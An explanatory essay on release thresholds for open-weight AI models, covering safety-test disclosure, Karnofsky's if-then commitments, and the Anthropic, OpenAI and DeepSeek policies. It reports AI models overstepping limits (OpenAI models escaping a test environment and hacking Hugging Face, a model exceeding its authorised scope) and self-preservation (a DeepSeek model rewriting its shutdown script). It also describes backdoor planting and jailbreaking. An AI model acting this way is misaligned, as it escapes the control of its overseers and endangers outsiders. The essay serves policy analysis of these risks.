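Shakeel Hashim thought DeepSeek might have skipped safety tests even without a pledge to release every model regardless of danger. In December 2025 he wrote in Transformer that the system card for DeepSeek V3.2, the document describing the model, mentioned no pre-release safety evaluations. DeepSeek claimed that V3.2 was only slightly behind the best American models. Hashim called it "extremely irresponsible" if the company had not tested the model, but he allowed that it might have done so without publishing the results. He thought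 V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried that a developer that doesn't test its models will not notice when one becomes dangerous.

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a much broader count, which Baptista reported for Reuters in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* (2026). The firm examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine had such a result by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

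The arithmetic is correct, but as Baptista notes, the percentage reflects only what companies published, and they may have tested more models privately. Arab48 reports in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) that the 857 releases include 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested one model and released it in ten sizes could therefore get credit for only one release out of ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their models differently.

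The count is generous in another respect, because a result on privacy or offensive language was enough for a model to be included, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026). SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding is more relevant to the pledge than the 3.6 per cent, because those are the risks that might justify withholding a model. The report gave no comparable figures for American companies, so it can't show how far behind the Chinese ones are.

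Some evidence of testing comes from outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese state-linked institute evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. But most of the reported results were anonymous, so a hospital or software company could not use them to judge a particular model. DeepSeek itself has published at least one unflattering figure. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a finding in the company's technical papers that users could trick its model into ignoring its safeguards up to three times as often as comparable models.

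None of this shows that a release pledge discourages testing, since none of the nine companies is known to have made an unconditional one. Other factors may discourage it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, and several people told its researchers that American chip restrictions leave less computing power for tests. Being able to withhold a model also doesn't guarantee that a developer will test it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer that can still withhold a model has more reason to test it than one that has promised to release it, but it may still need outside pressure.

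### People who never agreed to the risk

People who download a model can decide whether its benefits are worth the risks to them, but an attacker can use it to steal the records of patients who had no such choice. Greenblatt thinks publishing a moderately dangerous model would probably be beneficial, but he says it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to do so on its own authority. He would want an impartial and legitimate third party to decide, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly.

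Supporters can fairly reply that closed developers don't ask for consent either. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted environment during internal tests and hacked into Hugging Face. People outside OpenAI faced that risk even though the company had not published the models' weights. *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (Transformer, 2026) quotes Pramila Jayapal, a member of the US Congress, who accused AI companies of conducting "a massive public experiment". The public also never agreed to let a few companies keep the most capable AI for themselves. If every new technology needed the consent of everyone it might harm, there would be very few of them.

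A more reasonable demand is that someone answerable to the public should be able to examine a model before its release and object to releasing it. Governments can already do this to some extent. Tech Policy Press infers that Chinese officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they let the releases go ahead. But those officials don't answer to people in other countries, who may be harmed by misuse of these models. The unconditional pledge conflicts with the demand altogether, because the developer has already promised to release the model by the time any public body can examine it.

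### One rule for open and closed models

Amodei proposes to make testing compulsory. He published his statement on 27 July 2026, three days after the date of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open models, signed by many technology companies. American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that the ban under consideration would do little for safety, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks.

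Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He thinks whether open models are riskier should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

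Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as heading towards a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. Every other frontier laboratory signed the letter. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei denied that he was trying to shield his business. The letter's leading signatory also has an interest. Nvidia sells chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI should be great for chips.

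Amodei's rejection of a ban counts somewhat in his favour, since he acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Mandatory testing could still favour Anthropic, because a hosted model might pass with the help of filters and monitoring, which a developer cannot impose on people who download the weights. The statement doesn't specify a pass mark or what should happen to a model that fails. If nobody could publish such a model, the rule would effectively ban open release of the most dangerous models, while their hosted equivalents might stay on sale. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that assessed the proposals, found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities.

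In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), a commentary on AI news and policy, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to exempting open models from legal duties that their developers cannot fulfil, as supporters of open release sometimes propose. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require large developers to be able to shut a model down or cut off its users. It covers only hosted models, because nobody can shut down copies that other people hold. Open models therefore escape the requirement for the same reason that they are harder to control. Mowshowitz supports the bill anyway as a modest step, but he argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government finds out about it.

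The best reply is that a duty to recall published weights would prohibit all of them, though most are harmless. Mishcon de Reya recommends rules that focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. Mowshowitz could accept much of this. He thinks people can reasonably support open models up to some level of capability, and he admits that the dangerous level is higher than he expected. Supporters of open release can fairly take that admission as a reason to discount critics' current estimates.

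Mowshowitz is much less accommodating about artificial general intelligence. He says nobody can favour publishing it and also be "a fan of humanity", and he suspects that most advocates of open weights don't expect AI to become much more capable. Howard is an exception, since his argument about gatekeepers assumes that AI will become very powerful. Mowshowitz's answer to people who share Howard's fear is that publishing such a model would not keep power dispersed for long. If anyone could use it to cause a disaster, governments would watch and control what people did with their computers, leaving everyone less free than if the developer had never released it. This is a prediction about models that don't yet exist, but an unconditional pledge would cover them too.

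## How release thresholds work

Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests leaves open which results would count as a failure and what would happen to a model that failed. A release threshold settles both before anyone runs the test. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls such a rule an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. If a model has a particular dangerous capability, the developer will delay its release or further development until particular safeguards are in place.

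### A weapons adviser, from harm to delay

Karnofsky's example is a model that could guide someone with no special training through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The rule begins with that harm and an explanation of how AI would make it more likely. Some of these weapons are fairly cheap to make and need no materials that are especially hard to get. The main obstacle is expertise, which few people have, and very few of them want to build a weapon. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. A model that could replace the expert would give every user, including terrorists, such a coach.

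This explanation could be wrong. When Karnofsky wrote, researchers were still testing whether remote advice is enough, and he notes that strict controls on key supplies, such as made-to-order DNA, might stop even a well-advised novice. A developer that publishes its explanation at least lets outsiders check it.

Next, the developer defines a capability that would make the harm much more likely. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A vaguer definition, such as "knows dangerous biology", would include any model that had learned the contents of a textbook. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic,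 though he mentions the deaths and economic losses from COVID-19 as a reference point.

The developer then needs tests that would reveal the capability. Ideally, researchers would give the model to one group of novices and only search engines and textbooks to another, then compare how many in each group managed to make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can replace the weapon with something harmless, such as a pathogen that is similarly hard to produce but does not spread between humans. They can also ask a human expert to play the part of a future model and advise novices over a chat service. The exercise shows which steps are hardest, and researchers can use the transcripts to write questions for a quick automated test.

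Developers mostly use simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry, which are deliberately easier than advising an attacker. If a model answers them worse than a person working without AI, it is unlikely to replace an expert, and the developer can clear it without the more expensive tests. A high score is much less conclusive, because a model can know the right answers and still be unable to rescue a failing experiment. After a high score, the developer needs to run the more expensive tests.

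Tests can overstate a model's abilities if it memorised the answers during training, and understate them if testers fail to bring out what it can do. Anthropic (2026), in its published record of changes to its policy, admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A patient attacker might have got more out of the same model than the testers did.

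Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. Anthropic's first policy set this buffer at a sixfold gap in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 units, the warning threshold should be 10. If the developer retests after every fourfold increase, a model just below that threshold can reach at most 40 before its next test, which is still below the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict the gap with its methods.

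Once a model sets off the alarm, the developer in Karnofsky's example must meet two conditions. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting the advice. It must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, since a thief could undo any refusal training. Publishing the weights would violate both conditions, at least with current technology. The developer can choose its safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring, or removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. It can test them by hiring a red team, specialists who try to extract the forbidden advice, and approve the safeguards only if the team fails.

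A company that judges these results for its own product has an incentive to pass it. Karnofsky notes that some companies involve their boards or a wider group of staff in the decision, so that more people can notice a breach. He thinks that in the long run the system needs qualified outside auditors and legal force.

If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should not release the model or even store it. A company that finishes training a model it is not allowed to keep has wasted a very expensive training run, so it has to slow down when early tests show that the model is close to the tripwire.

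### The first policies

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this kind of policy in 2023, and Karnofsky worked with it on the definition. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The company defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. More capable models required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not provide them.

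At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Eight of the twelve policies define dangerous capabilities and state when the company would halt a release. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, and DeepSeek did not publish its conditions for releasing weights until a year later.

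Meta is on the list, although Zuckerberg is one of the best-known advocates of openness. In the policy that METR quotes, Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level if the company cannot reduce the risk. The levels depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that adds nothing to existing tools should not reach them.

California law also requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies still have considerable freedom to decide where to set their thresholds.

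### The levels at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table below compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, with the general levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes them.

| Threshold | What a model can do | What the developer undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Filter requests, vet users who need exemptions, keep looking for ways round the filters, protect the weights |
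| Anthropic: novel weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop a new one | Extend these protections to more uses, warn policymakers about the likeliest threats |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish the model's capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
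| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, improve security and red-teaming, submit risk reports to outside review |
| OpenAI: High | "Significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" | Have effective safeguards before deployment, and suitable security during development |
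| OpenAI: Critical | Create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent" | Have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release |

OpenAI applies its two levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat without human intervention, given suitable equipment. The Critical level applies during development because a model can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

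Both companies measure some of this help against a fixed date. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares a world that has the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If each model were compared only with the one before, a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any one of them crossing the threshold. The drawback of a fixed date is that a model can cross the threshold while adding nothing to what people can already get elsewhere. Supporters of open release will reasonably ask what anyone gains by restricting such a model.

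Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings as much improvement as a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the pace would bring as much as an 81-fold increase, the equivalent of two normal years. The company must also judge whether AI plausibly caused the doubling, rather than extra staff or computers, and whether the trend is likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

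Anthropic has also stopped attaching a fixed list of controls to each future level because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that the remaining risk is low. It recommends this standard to the whole industry. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay its own models to meet the standard, but only in certain competitive situations.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision if the company justifies it largely by arguing that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the complete risk report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Outside reviewers may publish criticism, but the policy gives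 them no veto.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's account of how each kind of harm could happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that this group may also review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still used the Critical level the following month.

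### Thresholds compared with the unconditional pledge

With a release threshold, release is still the normal outcome. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that was sufficiently far from every threshold. The company could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. Under such a rule, a dangerous capability delays a release only until the safeguards are in place.

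The earlier calculation compared releasing every model with withholding each one that failed a test. A developer with a threshold can also add safeguards to a model that fails and release it. Suppose the safeguards prevent 60 per cent of the harm but remove 10 per cent of the benefit, because filters hinder some legitimate users. The other numbers stay the same.

| Harm from a dangerous model (H) | Release everything | Withhold models that fail | Release models that fail, with safeguards |
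|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.18 | −0.19 |

When H is 10, the pledge still does better than withholding but worse than adding safeguards, because with safeguards a false alarm loses a tenth of a model's benefit rather than all of it. The safeguards need to prevent only a little over a fifth of the harm to do better than the pledge.

When H is 100, safeguards this weak are not enough, and the developer should withhold a failed model until its safeguards would prevent about 87 per cent of the harm. This calculation assumes hosted access, where the developer can keep its filters in place. Karnofsky's rule has the same structure, because it requires the developer to delay release until it has safeguards that reliably defeat a determined attacker.

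A buffer is also easier to justify when a model that fails the test can still be released. Setting the threshold further below the dangerous level catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. Flagging a safe model does a lot of harm if it keeps the model off the market, but fairly little if it only means adding an unnecessary filter.

Thresholds also make refusals to release a model more predictable. The software company that adapts Halden AI's models for hospitals worried that Halden might close its next model without warning. If Halden publishes its thresholds and how close each model comes to them, the company can see which capabilities would change the release terms and plan accordingly. This offers less certainty than the pledge to release every model, but probably enough for many businesses, because products such as hospital software rarely need a model that can help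 with weapons.

Writing the rule in advance also helps protect against a company that uses danger as an excuse. If Halden sets its threshold before it knows which model will be profitable, it cannot choose the threshold to suit that model. It could still interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor, so outsiders would need to see the tests as well as the rule.

Karnofsky argues that people with very different expectations of AI can accept the same threshold. Someone who thinks no model will ever be a competent weapons adviser should expect the rule to require little beyond testing, while someone who expects such a model next year gets safeguards in time. The pledge does not offer this compromise, because worried people would have to accept the release of every model even if their fears proved correct.

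A threshold gives a developer a commercial reason to prepare the required safeguards, since without them it has to delay a product that could be earning money. Under the pledge, Halden would release on the same date with or without the safeguards. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its third safety level.

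A more recent example concerns Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The company pays outsiders to find ways round its filters through a bug bounty. In February 2026 it set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding them as all the participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties for biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged its own success, and it might have done the work without a policy. Still, employees and critics can check a company's progress against a public goal with a date.

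Competition for staff may spread such practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but it describes a plausible way for a voluntary policy to affect competitors that never signed it.

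### Decisions since April 2026

A release threshold sets a minimum level of caution, and a developer can be more careful than it requires. Anthropic clarified in a policy update effective 2 April 2026 that it remained free to take measures such as a pause even when the policy did not require them. A developer also does not need a threshold to limit a release to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview that month.

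Anthropic later offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. In their June 2026 system card, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model can greatly help a weapons team without being able to replace such a specialist.

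Separate versions make sense because the right safeguards depend on who is using the model. A vaccine laboratory might need answers that a filter would rightly refuse to an anonymous user. With two versions, the developer can give the laboratory those answers without making them available to everyone. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from its filters for trusted users, and in 2024 the company said it would vet these users on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work.

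OpenAI followed the steps of a threshold more closely with GPT-6 Astra. In August it thought the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, after further tests, it announced that Astra was its first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

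OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. According to Axios, the company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Other users got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests but can still do other work, so the public could use a model at OpenAI's highest danger level. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The safety benefit depends on how well the refusals withstand attempts to get round them.

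OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI gave Astra as an example of how it holds back models that need more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from training to employee use, and another before it reaches outsiders. It also asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its next stage.

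*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had reached its own threshold for automated research. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers a doubling of progress that the company expects as well as one that it observes.

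The forecast gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold, but it makes the consequences less clear. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses this threshold. According to Anthropic, none of its released models had yet crossed it.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved technical staff to safety and security work. The company will wait 14 days before it uses any newly trained model for AI research. Amodei called the postponement a precaution rather than a response to a specific risk. He also acknowledged "costly delays" in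 launching models, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

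## Thresholds for publishing model weights

Most of the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies depend on the developer hosting the model. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, for example, it could not monitor the copies other people ran, and a skilled team could train away the model's refusals. A threshold for publishing weights therefore has to be based on the versions others could run, which may behave very differently from the one on the developer's website.

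### What a test of the weights must cover

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November 2026. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the host's filters on and 40 per cent of the time without them. Testing only the filtered service would therefore have missed most of the problem.

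The result slightly weakens the earlier finding by Tse and colleagues that publishing weights does not clearly raise the risk of losing control of AI. A downloaded copy would behave like the unfiltered model unless its user added new filters. But rewriting a script in a test falls far short of escaping human control, so the result is weak evidence about that risk.

The safeguards inside the model can fail too. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections while leaving its other abilities intact. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and standard tests often missed the damage.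 A hospital could unknowingly make a model less safe by training it on the hospital's own paperwork.

In a serious test of weights, the developer switches off every safeguard that runs on its own servers, then has specialists retrain the model to be as harmful as they can make it. The result also has to hold for years, because people can apply future fine-tuning methods to weights published today.

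Few developers test this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation approaches designed for open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family had been evaluated with all four of the approaches they checked for, and most had been evaluated with none.

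### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for severe risks before it had a public policy. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao, September 2025) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the company had completed an internal evaluation. DeepSeek had not published the results, and the evaluation's scope and timing were unknown.

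On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules. It writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions (translated from Exame). The two channels, DeepSeek's hosted service and publication of the weights, each need separate approval.

The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the chosen release channel reduce the risk enough. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek rewrites the rules! Not every model can be open"; 程, 2026) gives the fullest account of these steps. As 刘 explains, DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so. This distinction is useful for a hosted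 model but less reassuring for published weights, because users can train a new tendency into the model.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API, and uses the comparison to place the model in one of three levels.

| Level | Where the model stands in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
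|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

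DeepSeek assigns a separate level in each area, since a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be unusually good at something dangerous. If Halden's model lagged behind open rivals in biology but matched the best closed models at breaking into networks, it would be L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattack. The L3 result alone would block publication of the weights unless Halden could show a safety margin.

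The comparison with closed models may be less accurate than the comparison with open ones. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so a simple test through the API would underestimate its abilities. DeepSeek would then err on the side of caution by placing some of its own models in L3 sooner than necessary.

Accounts of the policy differ on which models DeepSeek must test without the service filters. 刘 and Exame write that every candidate for open release gets this test, while 程 and IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, list it as a condition for L2. Unless L1 models also need the test, they might be released after being tested only with the filters on. The test leaves refusal training in place, so it shows how the model would behave for an ordinary user who downloads it. To find out what an attacker could turn the model into, a developer also needs to test it after hostile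 fine-tuning.

### The red line and the safety margin

In DeepSeek's policy, a red line marks a risk that the company considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek draws on red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that is still developing.

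A model might be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without safeguards has a risk of 120 and the red line is 100. On DeepSeek's own service, filters, monitoring and refusal training reduce the risk to 60, which leaves a margin of 40. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, the filters and monitoring no longer help. Suppose also that the refusal training is easy to remove, and the only lasting protection is that DeepSeek left some dangerous material out of the training data, which lowers the risk to 110. That is still above the red line, so DeepSeek could host the model but not publish it. The L2 rules reflect the same reasoning by directing DeepSeek to prefer safeguards that still work after publication.

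DeepSeek's real policy sets no minimum margin or other such numbers, so two careful committees could follow it and reach different decisions on the same model. ChinaTechNews notes that the company also has not committed to publishing its full analyses for the most capable models.

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee must approve any L2 or L3 weights before they are published. Its seven or more members include a chair and two deputy chairs, and come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The policy requires the teams that evaluate a model's safety to be independent of the teams that manage its release.

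According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, DeepSeek may delay publication, release a different version of the model or limit particular abilities if it cannot show a margin. Customers might still be able to use the original through the website or API.

Each release must include a model card, a document describing the model. The card will confirm that DeepSeek carried out the evaluation, name the risk areas, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give the reasons for release. It covers only the file DeepSeek published, not altered copies. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a secret trigger, in one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file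 has been altered, before testing the model's behaviour.

### What changed after Liang's forecast

In May, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open. The December policy makes their open release conditional, because the strongest models are the most likely to reach L3. L1 models are still usually published.

The policy could also end DeepSeek's practice of publishing the same model that it hosts. With separate approvals for hosting and publishing, DeepSeek can host a model without publishing its weights, so its paying customers could have a stronger model than people who rely on downloads.

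DeepSeek did not close any model when it published the policy, or name any that it intended to close. It reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, which it credits with speeding up research, letting outsiders inspect models, and reducing dependence on any single system that might fail. It also kept the permissive MIT licence, which lets companies use and modify its models commercially.

The L3 rule may rarely apply because, according to Liang, DeepSeek cannot afford to train models as large as the biggest American ones. If its models stay behind the best closed ones in all four risk areas, none will reach L3, and DeepSeek could publish them all without having to show a margin. The rule would matter most if DeepSeek caught up, when customers would also gain most from the weights. Inc. Russia points out that without the weights, companies with confidential data might have to depend on DeepSeek's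 cloud service or turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others.

### Inkling and the readiness of defenders

In July 2026, the American developer Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which users can adapt to their own needs. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company explains that it considers both whether a model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. The ecosystem is ready when organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and when researchers have developed tools that help AI strengthen defences on a large scale.

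Halden's hospital test shows why readiness matters. If hospitals fix the flaws the model exploited, the model becomes less dangerous to them even though its abilities have not changed. Thinking Machines therefore expects that some models it withholds could become safe enough to publish later.

Defenders learn to resist capable models partly by working with them, but wider access also lets in more potential attackers. Thinking Machines therefore proposes widening access in stages, through a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and vetting of defenders. At each stage, it would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. It warns that the stages must move quickly, because defenders gain little from practising with an obsolete model.

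The company tested whether the Inkling models would help with weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse. One set of tests covered 17 languages and paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, using text, images and sound. The results were similar to those of other open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities.

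Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It compared dangerous abilities, but also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility or its ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. It looked at these factors because a model can be easier to misuse than its rivals without being more capable.

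Neither Inkling model is among the most capable, so Thinking Machines did not have to rely much on its question about the ecosystem. That question would be harder to answer for a stronger model. The company names no measurement that would show when defenders are ready, such as the share of hospitals that have installed a fix.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with the weights. Its researchers trained one version of the model, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats, and another to solve hacking exercises. This is a harder test than switching off filters because the researchers were adding dangerous skills as well as removing obstacles.

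OpenAI reported that the altered versions of gpt-oss performed worse than o3, one of its closed models. It had already judged o3 to be below its High level in biology and cybersecurity, so it could conclude that the altered versions were below that level too. It also compared them with other open models and found that publishing gpt-oss would increase the biological abilities available in open models at most slightly.

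In its study, OpenAI asked whether the model reached a predefined level of danger and how much it would add to what people could already download. The result is fairly reassuring about most attackers of the time, because few had OpenAI's expertise or computing power. It is less informative about what a government could do with the weights, or what ordinary users could do with methods nobody had invented yet.

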